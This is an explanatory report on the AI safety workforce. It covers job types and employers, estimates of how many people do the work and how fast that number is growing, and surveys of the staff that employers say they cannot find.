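# The AI safety workforce: its size, its hiring bottlenecks and the supply of talent

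## Who does AI safety work and what a hiring bottleneck is

The AI safety workforce consists of the people whose paid work is to reduce serious risks from advanced artificial intelligence (AI). Many do technical AI safety, which is research and engineering to make AI systems behave as intended and to test, understand and secure them. Others work on AI governance, which covers the laws, standards, policies and institutions that direct how people build and use AI. The workforce also includes people who recruit, train, manage and fund the researchers and policy specialists. Estimates of its size differ partly because they include different groups of people.

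AI safety employers complain that they cannot find the staff they need, while many applicants complain that they cannot get in. Both complaints can be true, and explaining how requires answering several narrower questions. How many people do the work now, and how fast is that number growing? Which staff do employers struggle to find, and why do they reject other applicants? How many newcomers can one experienced researcher supervise? Are managers, founders and grantmakers scarcer than researchers, and which technical or political skills are hardest to hire? How do teams recruit as they grow, and how did cybersecurity, engineering and biomedical research respond to similar shortages? There are also larger disputes about whether money, people or management limits growth, how many researchers would be enough, and how much of the work AI systems can do.

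The published evidence comes from a small group of organisations. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026), a review of about three years of writing on hiring in the field, warns that it relies heavily on a few organisations that publish a lot. The main ones are MATS, which trains new researchers, and Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), a large philanthropic funder. Both see the labour market from the perspective of those who train and fund newcomers.

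### The jobs

*AI safety technical research*, by the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, places technical work on a spectrum from empirical research, which means experiments on existing models, to theoretical research, which is closer to mathematics and concerns how future systems might behave. Most jobs are empirical. In both kinds of research, research leads propose projects and set direction, while contributors carry out the projects.

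A technical researcher at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, might train a language model to defeat the company's own safety techniques and then measure how well it does. Anthropic lists this as a sample project in *Research Engineer / Scientist, Alignment Science*, an undated job advertisement that refers to the Claude 4 models of 2025 and offers a base salary of $315,000 to $340,000. Applicants need experience in software or machine-learning engineering and some experience in empirical AI research, but they don't need formal credentials.

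Research engineers build the software on which experiments run. The AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a British government body, was looking for one in June 2026. Its job advert, *Research Engineer*, gives example projects that include a study in which several humans and AI systems converse and play a game together, and a pipeline to collect and analyse publicly available AI agents (programs that carry out tasks over many steps). In practice, the roles of engineer and researcher overlap. Farquhar and Shah (2026), in *We're hiring! (July 2026)*, describe a single role of "member of technical staff" on Google DeepMind's AGI Safety and Alignment Team, which some people fill more as engineers and others more as scientists. Candidates may use AI coding agents in every engineering interview, and Farquhar and Shah expect most of those who choose not to use them to fail.

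An evaluator measures what a model can do and how it behaves. METR, a non-profit in Berkeley, runs new models on sets of tasks, checks the results and writes them up for regulators, the public and system cards, which are the documents companies publish about a model's abilities and risks. METR's job listing *Member of Technical Staff, Evaluation Execution* calls for someone who reads closely enough to spot bugs in the transcripts of a run, because a bug can make a strong model look weak. The advertised pay is $286,000 to $503,000.

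Policy analysts spend more of their time on documents and people. The *Legislative Analyst* post at Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, involves tracking bills, hearings, congressional letters and agency actions on AI, and drafting memos about them. Think-tank work overlaps with this, but the *Researchers / Senior Researchers* posts at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) also involve longer research projects, replies to official requests for information, and contact with agencies and AI companies.

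The research manager's role is the least familiar to outsiders. At MATS, each newcomer has a mentor who guides the research and a research manager who keeps the project and the person on course. *About my Job* describes one research manager's work in London in 2025. The manager met each newcomer weekly for about half an hour to discuss progress, well-being, the next experiments and the coming week's goals, and spent roughly another hour per person commenting on drafts, helping with job applications and solving practical problems. The manager had spent ten years as a technical product manager in finance, and did not always need to understand a newcomer's work in technical depth. MATS's *Research Manager* (2026) fits that account, requiring two to five years of experience in some mix of project management, people management, research, policy or mentoring. The pay in Berkeley is $130,000 to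 $180,000.

An operations lead is responsible for an organisation's contracts, payroll, recruitment and finances. *Operations Lead*, a 2025 METR advertisement, describes a job overseeing the organisation's finances, building its processes from scratch, and managing some people while doing other projects alone.

Grantmakers decide which outside projects to fund. Coefficient Giving's *GCR Grantmakers and Senior Generalists* (GCR stands for global catastrophic risks) describes each investigation as a practical research project on the question "Should this project be funded, and at what level?" Grantmakers also increasingly work out which organisations ought to exist and look for people to found them. Each grantmaker is responsible for more than $10 million of grants a year on average.

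Researchers with the same job title can work in different ways, and the difference matters to employers. In 2024 yams, Jones and colleagues, writing for MATS, sorted researchers into three types. A Connector links theory to experiment and starts new research agendas. An Iterator runs experiments quickly within an existing agenda. An Amplifier understands the research well enough to do some of it, but contributes most by managing people and projects and by communicating. The types blur with experience, as yams, Jones and colleagues acknowledge, but the labels are still in use.

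### The employers

Frontier labs are the companies that train the most capable AI models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Apart from pay, their main attraction is access, which Farquhar and Shah say includes frontier models, information about how the company produced them, and large amounts of computing power. They also argue that Google's safety choices influence policymakers. People in research posts explore new safety ideas, while those in implementation posts have the quite different job of putting those ideas into products, where they have to reduce harmful outputs without making the model worse at, say, coding. MATS found that labs fill implementation posts largely from their own engineering staff, so outsiders mostly compete for the research posts.

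Non-profits can offer independence from the companies whose models they study, and the better-funded ones pay well. In *Careers*, METR promises base salaries competitive with those of the top labs. Most small technical organisations, as yams and colleagues observe, grew up around one Connector's vision, and a newcomer should expect to work on that person's ideas.

Government institutes offer influence and unusual access. UK AISI tests models from several companies before their release and has direct lines to the Prime Minister's office. Its pay is lower, at £65,000 to £145,000 for most technical offers. The pension contribution depends only on base salary, which is £74,605 at the top level, where the rest of the pay is a technical allowance. Vetting also rules out some candidates before their skills are assessed. UK AISI notes that the middle levels of clearance usually require at least two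 years of recent residence in the United Kingdom, and the highest level ten or more, though some posts need no vetting of this kind.

Professors lead much of the research in universities, while also teaching and supervising students. They need a doctorate, and 80,000 Hours guesses that they earn less than researchers in companies and non-profits. Academics also tend to value work that connects today's language models to older ideas in AI, so universities have more room for people who do not want to study only the current technology. Universities also do policy research. *Frontier AI Research Lead*, a job advertisement from CSET, a policy centre at Georgetown University, describes a senior post that involves setting a research strategy, helping to hire and manage the analysts, and advising government.

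Start-ups pay wages in line with the technology industry, according to 80,000 Hours. They suit people who want to build something of their own, and incubators such as Catalyze Impact and Seldon Lab support founders, but many new organisations in the field collapse early. Grantmakers at funding organisations can affect dozens of projects without working full-time on any of them. Coefficient Giving, one such funder, hires at four levels, from staff who investigate single grants to those who run a whole programme.

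### From first course to senior post

*Roadmap through AI safety programs for early-career technical researchers* (2026) lays out the usual route into AI safety for someone like a software engineer with four years in industry and no research experience. It starts with a five- or six-day course from the training organisation BlueDot. The course gives an overview of the field and is easy to get into. Next comes ARENA, about a month of hands-on programming with the kind of neural network that underlies current language models. ARENA's organisers run it as an in-person bootcamp, but anyone can work through the material online.

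The engineer now lacks a research result. The standard way to get one is a part-time, unpaid, online fellowship such as SPAR, in which a small team works under a mentor for about three months with the aim of producing a first paper. The fellowship fits around a full-time job. People begin to drop out at this stage because one fellowship often yields nothing publishable, so many participants need to do several in a row on evenings and weekends.

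Those who get a result apply for a full-time, paid fellowship. At Pivotal, in London, a fellow spends nine weeks on one project alongside about 25 peers. Each fellow has weekly meetings with an outside mentor, weekly help from a research manager and a stipend of £6,000, or £8,000 for senior fellows. MATS fellows can apply to continue for another six to twelve months with funding. Many people get no further than applying to these programmes, because successful applicants have often published already.

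In AI governance, GovAI's *Open Positions* describes three-month fellowships in London, including an applied track for projects other than research. GovAI's *Research Manager (UK Fellowships)* describes a manager who coaches 10 to 15 fellows at a time. The fellows range from recent graduates to senior government officials.

After the fellowship, some candidates fail to get a first permanent job. Jobs described as "junior" can still require experience. Google DeepMind's *Research Engineer, AGI Safety and Alignment* (2026) sets a minimum of three years in software development or machine learning, which the engineer in this example has but a new graduate with the same fellowship does not. Employers also told MATS that three months is often too short to distinguish an independent researcher from one who does well under close supervision. For those who succeed, the whole move takes several months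 at best, and *Roadmap* puts the median at a year or more.

The last step, becoming a senior researcher, is the slowest. Senior researchers can choose research directions, work without supervision and supervise others. This takes research taste, the ability to judge which questions and experiments are worth pursuing. MATS's interviewees thought it perhaps the most essential skill and the hardest to teach. It is unclear how many people leave before they reach this stage, since few programmes publish what became of their fellows.

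### What a hiring bottleneck is

The size of this workforce can be measured by headcount or in full-time equivalents (FTEs). One FTE is one person's full working time, so five professors who each give one day a week to AI safety count as five people but one FTE. A stock is the number of people at a given moment, and a flow is the number who join or leave over a period. If a laboratory starts the year with 40 researchers, hires 12 and loses 5, it ends the year with a stock of 47, and the hires and departures are its flows. A training programme can produce a large flow of graduates while the stock of senior researchers barely changes.

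Suppose a non-profit has money for four more researchers and many applications from able graduates, but its two senior researchers already supervise as many people as they can. More money or more graduates would not help, but one more senior researcher would let the organisation hire several people at once. Senior researchers' time is its binding constraint, meaning that a little more of it would raise output now, while more of the other inputs would not. A hiring bottleneck is a binding constraint in recruitment, either a shortage of one sort of person or a slow step in choosing and training people.

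Absorptive capacity is the rate at which an organisation or a field can take in people or money without its work getting worse. If the same non-profit can train two newcomers a year, its absorptive capacity is two a year, however much money it has. If it hires six, the senior staff stop doing research and the newcomers learn badly.

Posts stay empty while applicants are rejected mostly because the applicants are not the people organisations are looking for. In John Teichman's interviews for MATS in late 2025, organisations short of supervisors looked for recruits who needed hardly any supervision. Promising juniors take up supervisors' scarce time, so having more of them apply does not fill these posts.

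The mismatch can also be in occupation. An organisation that needs a head of operations wants someone experienced who also cares about its mission. According to *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, the market mostly supplies committed junior candidates and senior candidates who lack that commitment, while the training programmes mainly produce researchers. Without a head of operations, an organisation may be unable to take on researchers it could otherwise hire.

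A post may stay vacant even when the right person applied. *New talent is coming to AI safety what happens next* (2026) draws on interviews with experienced professionals trying to enter the field and with people who hire in it. Some recruiters screened for attendance at the community's events and command of its vocabulary, and had trouble judging long careers spent elsewhere. Some employers preferred leaving a post empty to risking a bad hire. MATS also found larger organisations where internal headcount limits stopped teams from growing even though they had room to. A vacancy can therefore result from a shortage of talent, failure to recognise it, caution or bureaucracy. Training more researchers would help with the shortage but do little about the other causes, and counting vacancies and rejections does not show which cause is responsible.

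## How many people work on AI safety

The most detailed public estimate, from Stephen McAleese's *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025), puts the AI safety workforce at about 1,100 full-time equivalents in September 2025, with about 600 in technical work and about 500 in governance, policy and advocacy. It updates a count from 2022. The real number is probably higher, mainly because the count leaves out many people in universities and frontier labs, but nobody has measured how much higher.

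### The count of September 2025

McAleese compiled a list of organisations using Google searches and Gemini Deep Research, an AI tool that searches the web and writes up the results. For each organisation, McAleese checked the staff page, LinkedIn and the organisation's publications, then made what McAleese called "an intuitive guess" at the number of FTEs. McAleese added these guesses to get the total. The data also include each organisation's founding year and, for three that closed, the closing year. McAleese used these dates to calculate a total for every year since 2010 and fitted a curve to the totals.

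The largest technical entries are UK AISI with 50 FTEs, Anthropic with 40, METR with 31 and Google DeepMind with 30. More than half of the technical groups have five people or fewer. The European AI Office, which helps enforce the European Union's AI law, is the largest non-technical entry with 50 FTEs, followed by GovAI with 40.

The first published version listed 620 technical FTEs at 68 active organisations and 489 non-technical FTEs at 45. A reader then noticed that Apart Research, which runs research hackathons, appeared twice, with 10 FTEs in one row and 40 in the other. McAleese called this a mistake, and the corrected version has one row of 30 for Apart and a technical total of 604 at 67 organisations. McAleese also raised the non-technical total to 500 at 49 organisations after readers pointed out missing ones. These corrections are small, but they suggest how imprecise the individual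 entries are.

The 2025 count has no error range, but an earlier count can give a rough idea of the uncertainty. McAleese's *Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers* (2022) estimated that there were 277 technical and 86 non-technical researchers, which McAleese rounded to 300 and 100. It also gave a low and a high figure for each organisation. The low figures add up to 140 people and the high ones to 761. This range overstates the uncertainty, because it assumes that every estimate was wrong in the same direction. Applying the same proportions to the 2025 count of 1,100 would give a range of about 420 to 2,300.

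### How fast the workforce is growing

An increase from 400 FTEs to 1,100 in three years is growth by a factor of 2.75, or 40% a year. McAleese's fitted curve for technical FTEs rises by only 21% a year. At that rate, the number doubles every 3.6 years and grows by a factor of 1.8 in three.

Part of the gap comes from non-technical work, which the 21% does not cover. In the rounded figures, technical FTEs doubled between the counts (26% a year) while non-technical FTEs grew fivefold (71% a year). But McAleese's own fit for non-technical work gives about 30% a year, so a large gap remains there too. That fit is a straight line, which adds the same number of people every year. Its percentage growth rate therefore keeps falling, and the 30% can only be some kind of average.

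Most of the gap comes from revisions to past figures. Adding up the organisations on the 2025 list that already existed in 2022 gives a far larger workforce for that year than McAleese found at the time. The table below shows the difference. For non-technical FTEs in 2025, it uses 489, the sum of the published figures for individual organisations.

| | 2022, as counted in 2022 | 2022, from the 2025 list | 2025 | Yearly growth from the first figure | Yearly growth from the second figure |
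|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical | 277 | 386 | 604 | 30% | 16% |
| Non-technical | 86 | 294 | 489 | 78% | 18% |
| Total | 363 | 680 | 1,093 | 44% | 17% |

The two counts differ by 730 FTEs. According to the later list, 317 of those FTEs already existed in 2022. The other 413 are the FTEs at organisations founded since then, minus those at the three organisations that closed.

McAleese gave a reader two reasons for the higher past figures. First, the new list has more organisations. The Stanford Center for AI Safety, for example, dates from 2018 and has 20 FTEs on the 2025 list, but was not on the 2022 one. Second, McAleese assumed in 2022 that each organisation had grown steadily from nothing to its current size, whereas the 2025 model assumes that each one has been its current size since it opened.

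The new assumption is clearly false for some organisations. McAleese counted 15 technical researchers at Anthropic in 2022 and 40 in 2025, yet the new model puts all 40 there in 2021. GovAI grew from 10 to 40 between the counts, but the model puts all 40 there in 2018. The 17% annual growth rate is too low because the model assigns growth since 2022 to earlier years. The 40% rate is too high because it counts organisations that McAleese had overlooked as new.

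The same assumption probably makes the 21% too low as well, since it inflates the numbers for the early years. The model has about 50 people doing this research in 2015, but one reader who was around then remembered at most 30, and McAleese agreed that 50 was too high. The 2022 model, in which the field grows steadily from nothing, gave 28% a year. As a rough outside check, McAleese cites a 2022 Twitter thread by Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, who put the field at about ten groups of about ten researchers each, up from about 30 people in 2017, which works out at 27% a year. For technical work, growth of 20–30% a year seems the best guess.

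On that basis, the technical workforce would have reached roughly 770 to 820 FTEs by December 2026. This is an extrapolation, as nobody appears to have repeated the count since 2025. McAleese's earlier extrapolation, from a 2022 model, put the 2025 figure at 484 technical FTEs, about 20% below the 604 that McAleese later found.

Judging by the two lists, the technical workforce has grown mostly through new organisations, and very little inside the groups McAleese had already listed. Eighteen technical groups appear on both lists. Together they had 190 researchers in 2022 and 210 in 2025, by which time three of them had closed. Another 151 of the 604 technical FTEs work at organisations that existed in 2022 but were missing from the earlier list, and 243 work at organisations founded in 2023 or later. Some of the entries are doubtful (OpenAI falls from 20 to 15, for instance), but a few errors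 would not change the overall pattern.

### Who is missing from the list, and who should not be on it

A reader who works on technical safety at a university objected that McAleese had estimated only the number of people at AI safety organisations. Many people do safety work at places that do not describe themselves that way, and the reader expected this omission to outweigh any overcounting. McAleese agreed. The count excludes, for example, someone who thinks of themselves as a language-model researcher and splits their time between ordinary benchmarks and new alignment methods, as well as a professor who works only on safety but never uses the label.

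The same reader suggested looking through Chinese research institutes and the "responsible AI" centres at American universities. The technical list has only one group at a Chinese university, Yaodong Yang's at Peking University, with ten FTEs.

The 2025 list also has no general entry for people outside organisations. It names a couple of individuals and otherwise counts such people only if they belong to a listed group. In 2022 McAleese included a row of 80 for independent researchers, students writing theses on safety and participants in training programmes, after checking who had posted over about six months on the Alignment Forum, a site for technical discussion. That row made up more than a quarter of the technical total.

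Another reader noticed that McAleese always revises the estimates for past years upwards. The reader reasoned that if McAleese keeps discovering people who had been in the field for years, the present total must also be missing people, and could be too low by 50 to 100%. That would mean 900 to 1,200 technical FTEs. The inference is weakened by the change of model, which accounts for some of the upward revision. But the longer list also added about 150 FTEs at overlooked technical organisations, and there is no reason to think that it is complete.

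On the non-technical side, by contrast, the errors are overcounts. The list gives the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, at Cambridge, 25 FTEs. A member of the centre replied that it covers a broad range of ethics, governance and humanities topics, and that perhaps a quarter of its work concerns the governance of very advanced AI. That would be about six FTEs. The same person expected similar problems with other broad institutes, such as the Ada Lovelace Institute (15 FTEs). McAleese had guessed what fraction of each institute's staff worked on safety, and accepted that some guesses might be too high.

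This argument was already going on in 2022, when a reader said they had it on good authority that CSET had well under ten researchers focused on safety. McAleese kept the estimate at 10, and the 2025 list has 20. CSET is a policy centre that studies semiconductors, military AI and the labour market, so whether it counts as doing AI safety depends on the definition, which has widened. In 2022 McAleese counted work to reduce existential risk, meaning the risk of human extinction or something about as bad and as permanent. The 2025 technical list also includes people who work on AI security and on the misuse of models.

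The technical figure is probably too low, and the non-technical figure is too high if only work on the most extreme risks is counted.

### Other estimates of the whole field

In December 2022, 80,000 Hours estimated that about 400 people were working directly on reducing existential risk from AI, with a 90% confidence interval of 200 to 1,000, and guessed that three quarters of them did technical work. This estimate agrees well with McAleese's 2022 count but is not independent of it.

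80,000 Hours estimated the AI safety workforce at roughly 400 full-time equivalents (FTEs), with about 310 in technical work and about 110 in governance and strategy. Each of these two figures is the geometric mean (the cube root of the product) of estimates from three methods. McAleese's list, with small changes, gave 267 technical FTEs and 81 in governance and strategy. A method based on AI Watch, a database of organisations, gave 196 and 151. The third method, which added a share of all academic computer science to a list of organisations, gave 580 and 100.

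Including the best available estimate of the academic workforce, 580 people, roughly doubles or triples the technical total. But the estimate's confidence interval ran from 125 to 1,848, so the size of the academic workforce is close to unknown.

80,000 Hours also guessed that about 800 more people worked in complementary roles, such as operations and management. It compared the numbers of staff and researchers at organisations with good data to get this figure. The interval was 2 to 2,357, so the figure is very uncertain.

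Qureshi (2025), in *New 80,000 Hours problem profile on the risks of power-seeking AI*, announced a replacement for the article that gave the figure of 400. 80,000 Hours has since written of "only a few thousand people" focused on the most important challenges from AI, which include a small group using AI to seize power as well as people losing control of AI systems. This does not have to conflict with McAleese's 1,100, because support staff and a somewhat wider definition are enough to explain the difference. The 400 direct workers and 800 supporting staff of 2022 come to 1,200, and three years of growth at 21 to 30% would bring the total to between 2,100 and 2,600. 80,000 Hours may have reasoned quite differently.

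### Safety staff at the frontier labs

The figures for the labs are the least certain part of McAleese's list. It has 40 technical FTEs at Anthropic, 30 at Google DeepMind and 15 at OpenAI, plus 10 governance staff at each of the last two. One reader thought that Google DeepMind's safety team had more than 40 people, and another was surprised that the figures for Google DeepMind and Anthropic were so low. McAleese explained that the figures were based on the companies' research agendas and publications, and covered teams working full-time on technical safety or interpretability (the study of a model's inner workings). McAleese accepted that the list could be missing many staff who sometimes work on safety.

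A much higher figure came out in March 2026. In a Bloomberg opinion column, *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, Olson (2026) made what she called a "rough estimate" of the number of people responsible for AI safety. According to *Safety's rounding error*, Mentat's short summary of the column, the estimate was about 373 full-time safety staff among more than 11,000 employees at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, or 3.4%. The summary gives about 200 for OpenAI and two or three for xAI, which would leave about 170 for Google DeepMind and Anthropic together. These figures are second-hand and come from a columnist's tally, so they are best taken as an order of magnitude.

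OpenAI therefore has 15 technical FTEs in one count and about 200 safety staff in the other. The difference probably comes from definitions, since hiring cannot explain a thirteenfold gap between counts made six months apart. McAleese used publications to find people who do safety research. Mentat points out that Olson's column leaves "safety role" undefined, and that alignment research, red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses), trust and safety, and policy are different jobs. The company counts someone who tracks down abusive accounts, or who trains a filter to block questions about weapons, as a safety employee, but that person would probably never appear on an alignment paper. The labs' product-focused implementation jobs fall between this kind of work and research.

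The figure of 15 is the better guide to how many people at OpenAI research how to control advanced AI, and 200 is the better guide to how many people it pays to make its products safer in any sense. The figure of 15 is probably too low. McAleese's figure for OpenAI in 2022 was 20, and it would be strange if the company's safety research had shrunk since then, because its total staff grew from about 300 in 2021 to about 3,000 in 2025, according to a figure that a reader quoted.

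Replacing the 105 FTEs that McAleese lists at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind with Olson's 373 would raise the worldwide total from about 1,100 to about 1,370. The safety share of lab staff changes more, from about 1% with McAleese's figure to 3.4% with Olson's. Both percentages are of all employees, including sales, legal and office staff, so safety's share of research staff must be higher. An average over four companies also hides large differences between them, since one has three safety staff and another has 200.

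The share may well be falling. Mentat mentions a report, published three days after the column, that OpenAI planned to nearly double its headcount in 2026. Unless its safety teams grow as fast, they will become a smaller part of the company.

*How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (2026) avoids the problem of job titles by examining what the companies publish. It tests a ranking that many people in the field assume is true, with Anthropic first, Google DeepMind and OpenAI next, and Meta and xAI lower. Publications are easier to classify than jobs, but companies keep some safety research private, and publications provide no information about the staff who work on products.

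### Job postings and the number of AI developers

Data on job advertisements are more recent than any headcount. According to LinkedIn data reported in InternetUA's *Компанії різко нарощують найм фахівців із безпеки ШІ* (2026), an article on a Ukrainian technology news site, AI safety vacancies rose by 91% in the year to about October 2026. LinkedIn's chief executive, Daniel Shapero, described the trend at the company's Talent Connect conference.

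This does not mean that the workforce in McAleese's sense nearly doubled, because the category is very broad. It includes technical researchers, policy analysts and people who check compliance with regulations. InternetUA's examples include an analyst at Anthropic who works on child protection and a strategist at Google who works on the safety of children and families. Few of the people in McAleese's count do similar work.

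Postings also count new openings, which can double while the workforce grows modestly. Suppose a field of 1,000 people advertises 200 jobs one year and 382 the next, a rise of 91%. If employers fill every post and nobody leaves, the workforce grows by 20% in the first year and 32% in the second. In practice, some posts stay empty and some people leave, so growth would be slower. The LinkedIn figure is decent evidence that demand for safety staff of all kinds accelerated in 2026, but weak evidence of how many people now work on the risks from the most advanced systems.

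In 2026, CSET published an estimate of the number of people who develop AI in the United States, which can be compared with the number of safety staff. Its researchers defined AI development jobs as those that need specialised knowledge and contribute directly to the technical development of AI systems, which excludes people who merely use AI tools at work. They trained a machine-learning classifier to identify such jobs in American postings between January 2010 and February 2026, and found 331,445 postings during 2025. They estimated from a separate set of employee profiles that there were about 519,000 AI development workers in March 2026. This is less than 1% of American employment and well below earlier counts of the AI workforce, which combined developers and users.

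Compared with that number, 1,100 safety FTEs amount to about one for every 470 AI developers. This ratio is crude. The safety figure is worldwide while the developer figure covers one country, so the true worldwide ratio is lower. But most of those 519,000 people don't work on frontier models, because the definition includes anyone who fine-tunes or deploys an AI system, for instance at a bank or a hospital. McAleese made a similar objection in 2022 to Todd's comparison of about 100 safety researchers with more than 100,000 people working on AI capabilities. McAleese would count only researchers who advance the state of the art, and thought there were far fewer of them, though almost certainly still more than there were safety researchers.

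It is also unclear whether the safety workforce is catching up with the capabilities workforce. One reader of McAleese's 2025 count guessed that the capabilities workforce was growing by 30 to 40% a year, based on the growth of the labs and of the number of machine-learning papers. If that is right, and technical safety is growing by between 20 and 30% a year, then safety researchers are becoming a smaller share of AI researchers even though their number is rising.

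### The estimates side by side

| Date | Estimate | Who is included | Method | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | About 100, up from about 30 in 2017 | Researchers in AI safety groups | About ten groups of about ten people | Todd, cited by McAleese |
| September 2022 | 277 technical and 86 non-technical (140 to 761 in total) | Full-time equivalent researchers on existential risk from AI, including independents | List of organisations with a guess for each, plus a count of forum authors | McAleese |
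| December 2022 | About 400 (200 to 1,000), plus about 800 in complementary roles | FTEs working directly on existential risk from AI, including some academics | Geometric mean of three methods | 80,000 Hours |
| September 2025 | 604 technical and 500 non-technical | FTEs at AI safety organisations, safety teams and research groups | List of organisations with a guess for each | McAleese |
| After 2022 | "A few thousand" | People focused on the most important challenges from AI | Not broken down | 80,000 Hours |
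| March 2026 | About 373, or 3.4% of staff | Full-time safety staff at four frontier labs, with "safety" undefined | Columnist's tally | Olson, as reported by Mentat |

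## What employers say they cannot find

Since 2016, a few organisations have asked employers which staff they lack. The most recent surveys found fairly consistently that AI safety employers are mainly short of people who can do good work with little supervision and people who can supervise others. The evidence is thin, because no survey had more than 38 respondents and most of the organisations behind the surveys also train or advise people who want these jobs.

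### Surveys of effective altruist leaders, 2016 to 2019

The early surveys covered organisations in effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to find and carry out the most effective ways of doing good. Its priorities included global health, animal welfare and reducing the risks from AI. In August 2016, 80,000 Hours asked 16 of these organisations whom they wanted to hire. Ten were looking for generalist researchers, who can investigate many kinds of question (80,000 Hours, *What skills are effective altruist organisations missing*, 2017).

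A year later, 80,000 Hours asked 38 people, most of them leaders or staff of such organisations, how much money would have compensated them for a typical recent hire being unavailable, to them or anyone else, for another three years. *What are the most important talent gaps in the effective altruism community?* (2017) reports a median answer of $1 million for a senior hire and $250,000 for a junior one. 80,000 Hours asked nearly the same question in 2018, and *What skills or experience are most needed within professional effective altruism* (2018) reports medians of $3 million and $450,000. Nine of the 27 people who answered for senior staff wanted at least $10 million.

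80,000 Hours called the two years' answers very similar, although the median for a senior hire had tripled. In 2018 the answers for a senior hire ranged from $380,000 at the tenth percentile to $20 million at the ninetieth, and with 27 answers that far apart, the median can move a lot by chance. The second survey was also not an independent check on the first, because many of the same organisations took part and, as 80,000 Hours warned, respondents might have read the earlier results.

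In 2018, leaders also rated their organisations as more constrained by talent (2.8 on a scale from 0 to 4) than by funding (1.5). The median respondent in 2017 thought that doubling the pool of talent would let their organisation do 40% more good, compared with 28% for doubling its funding.

All this is weak evidence about AI safety in particular. Only five of the 32 respondents with a named employer in 2018 worked at an organisation devoted to AI. Respondents most often wanted operations and management skills for their own organisations, with 20 mentions each, while machine learning or AI expertise had 11. The most relevant question, which received only 18 answers, was how much Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) should pay to add one person to the community who could get a technical safety job at OpenAI, DeepMind or the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an early AI safety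 non-profit. The median answer was $2.5 million.

### The dispute over the sums

Readers were soon puzzled that organisations which valued a recent hire at millions grew slowly and turned away people who seemed qualified. 80,000 Hours replied in October 2018, in *Many EA orgs say they place a lot of financial value on…*, that these valuations were for people the organisations had already found, trained and come to trust. They would still have to do all of that for a new recruit, who might not work out, and each manager could take on only a few. 80,000 Hours roughly estimated that the organisations had hired 30 to 50 people between them over the previous year.

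One commenter objected that if new staff are so expensive to train, a job offer is worth less than the published sums suggest, because most of the training comes after the offer. People choosing between a job at one of these organisations and a well-paid career with large donations would therefore have been using the wrong numbers. Another commenter thought organisations were "talent-constrained" only for senior people, such as those ready to run a research group. Organisations would take nearly all of these they could get, but junior applicants would always outnumber the places because nobody can manage dozens of trainees at a time. The person who wrote the survey question conceded that its framing was "probably a mistake".

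The following month, 80,000 Hours dropped the general claim. *Think twice before talking about 'talent gaps'* argued that a field lacks particular skills and hardly ever lacks talent as such. For AI, it listed machine-learning researchers who understood alignment and could do field-defining work, people able to run a small non-profit or academic institute, researchers who could bring order to ill-defined questions of strategy and policy, and people with the experience to hold influential government posts. Narrower profiles are harder to fill, so a severe shortage may be a sign that most people cannot help with it.

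*The career and the community* (2019) describes talented people, particularly recent graduates, who had heard that the movement was short of talent, could not find jobs in it and became disillusioned.

80,000 Hours' *Why do some organisations say their recent hires are worth so much?* (May 2019) gave four possible explanations for the sums. Respondents may have been wrong, as most had answered within a couple of minutes. They may have put a low value on money because they could easily raise more. They may have been counting the cost of running another hiring round. Or their hires may have been much better than the next candidates.

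80,000 Hours illustrated the last explanation with invented figures. Suppose that every hire takes up $100,000 worth of a manager's time each year, and that three candidates would produce work worth $150,000, $110,000 and $100,000. Once the manager's time is subtracted, they are worth $50,000, $10,000 and nothing. The best candidate produces 36% more than the runner-up but is worth five times as much to the organisation. This seems the most useful idea from the dispute, because it explains how an employer can badly want staff and still reject good applicants. 80,000 Hours did not know how much each explanation contributed, and advised job seekers and funders not to rely on the precise sums.

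The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), which runs events and other services for the movement, worked with 80,000 Hours on the next survey, in mid-2019. Thirty-three of the 56 people who received it replied. The ratings for talent and funding had barely changed, but respondents could now also name other constraints. Ten of the 17 comments that CEA published mention management, mentoring or the capacity to take on new people. One respondent wrote that their organisation could hire more researchers if it could offer them better supervision. AI safety employers made the same complaint six years later.

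### Iterators, Connectors and Amplifiers

In 2023, three CEA staff members, Justen, Base and Li, surveyed people who worked specifically on AI safety at organisations such as OpenAI, DeepMind, Redwood and GovAI. They wrote to 54 experts and 19 replied. The experts ranked information security specialists first among the groups the field should make more effort to reach, followed by academics in machine learning or computer science and promising doctoral students in machine learning. Those who worked on governance ranked current policymakers second. Justen and colleagues warn that the results are best read as the views of experts whom experienced CEA staff happen to know. The question was also about outreach rather than hiring, and experts may want more contact with security specialists even if there are few jobs for them.

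Much more detail came from MATS, where yams and colleagues held 31 anonymous interviews in the winter and spring of 2024. The interviews lasted from 30 minutes to two hours, and interviewees included senior researchers, heads of organisations, funders and policy experts. The team initially set out to investigate a common claim that the field mainly lacked research leaders, and found it only partly true. That shortage was mostly in medium-sized organisations, and even there the ability to work with people often mattered more than original ideas.

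yams and colleagues introduced the division of researchers into Connectors, Iterators and Amplifiers. Connectors, such as Paul Christiano and Buck Shlegeris, usually take a long time to produce anything useful because they first have to absorb several competing theories and argue about them with other experts. Iterators, such as Ethan Perez and Neel Nanda, can contribute early on, and some develop good research taste as they work. Amplifiers need the least preparation, and organisations often hire people for this role who have had little exposure to AI safety.

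Each kind of employer had its own order of preference:

| Employer | First preference | Second preference |
|---|---|---|
| Safety teams at frontier labs | Iterators | Amplifiers |
| Technical organisations with fewer than 10 FTEs | Iterators | Machine-learning engineers |
| Technical organisations with 10 to 30 FTEs | Amplifiers | Iterators |
| Funders of independent researchers | Iterators | Connectors |

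The labs wanted experienced people to work through a long backlog of experiments. Small organisations already had a founder with a research vision, and usually a founder who could manage people, so they wanted others to carry out the work. As organisations approached about 20 staff, they came to need managers badly. Funders thought there were plenty of able applicants, but would have liked more proposals on established lines of research and fewer speculative new ones. Universities also wanted Iterators most, though they valued Connectors more than the labs and small organisations did.

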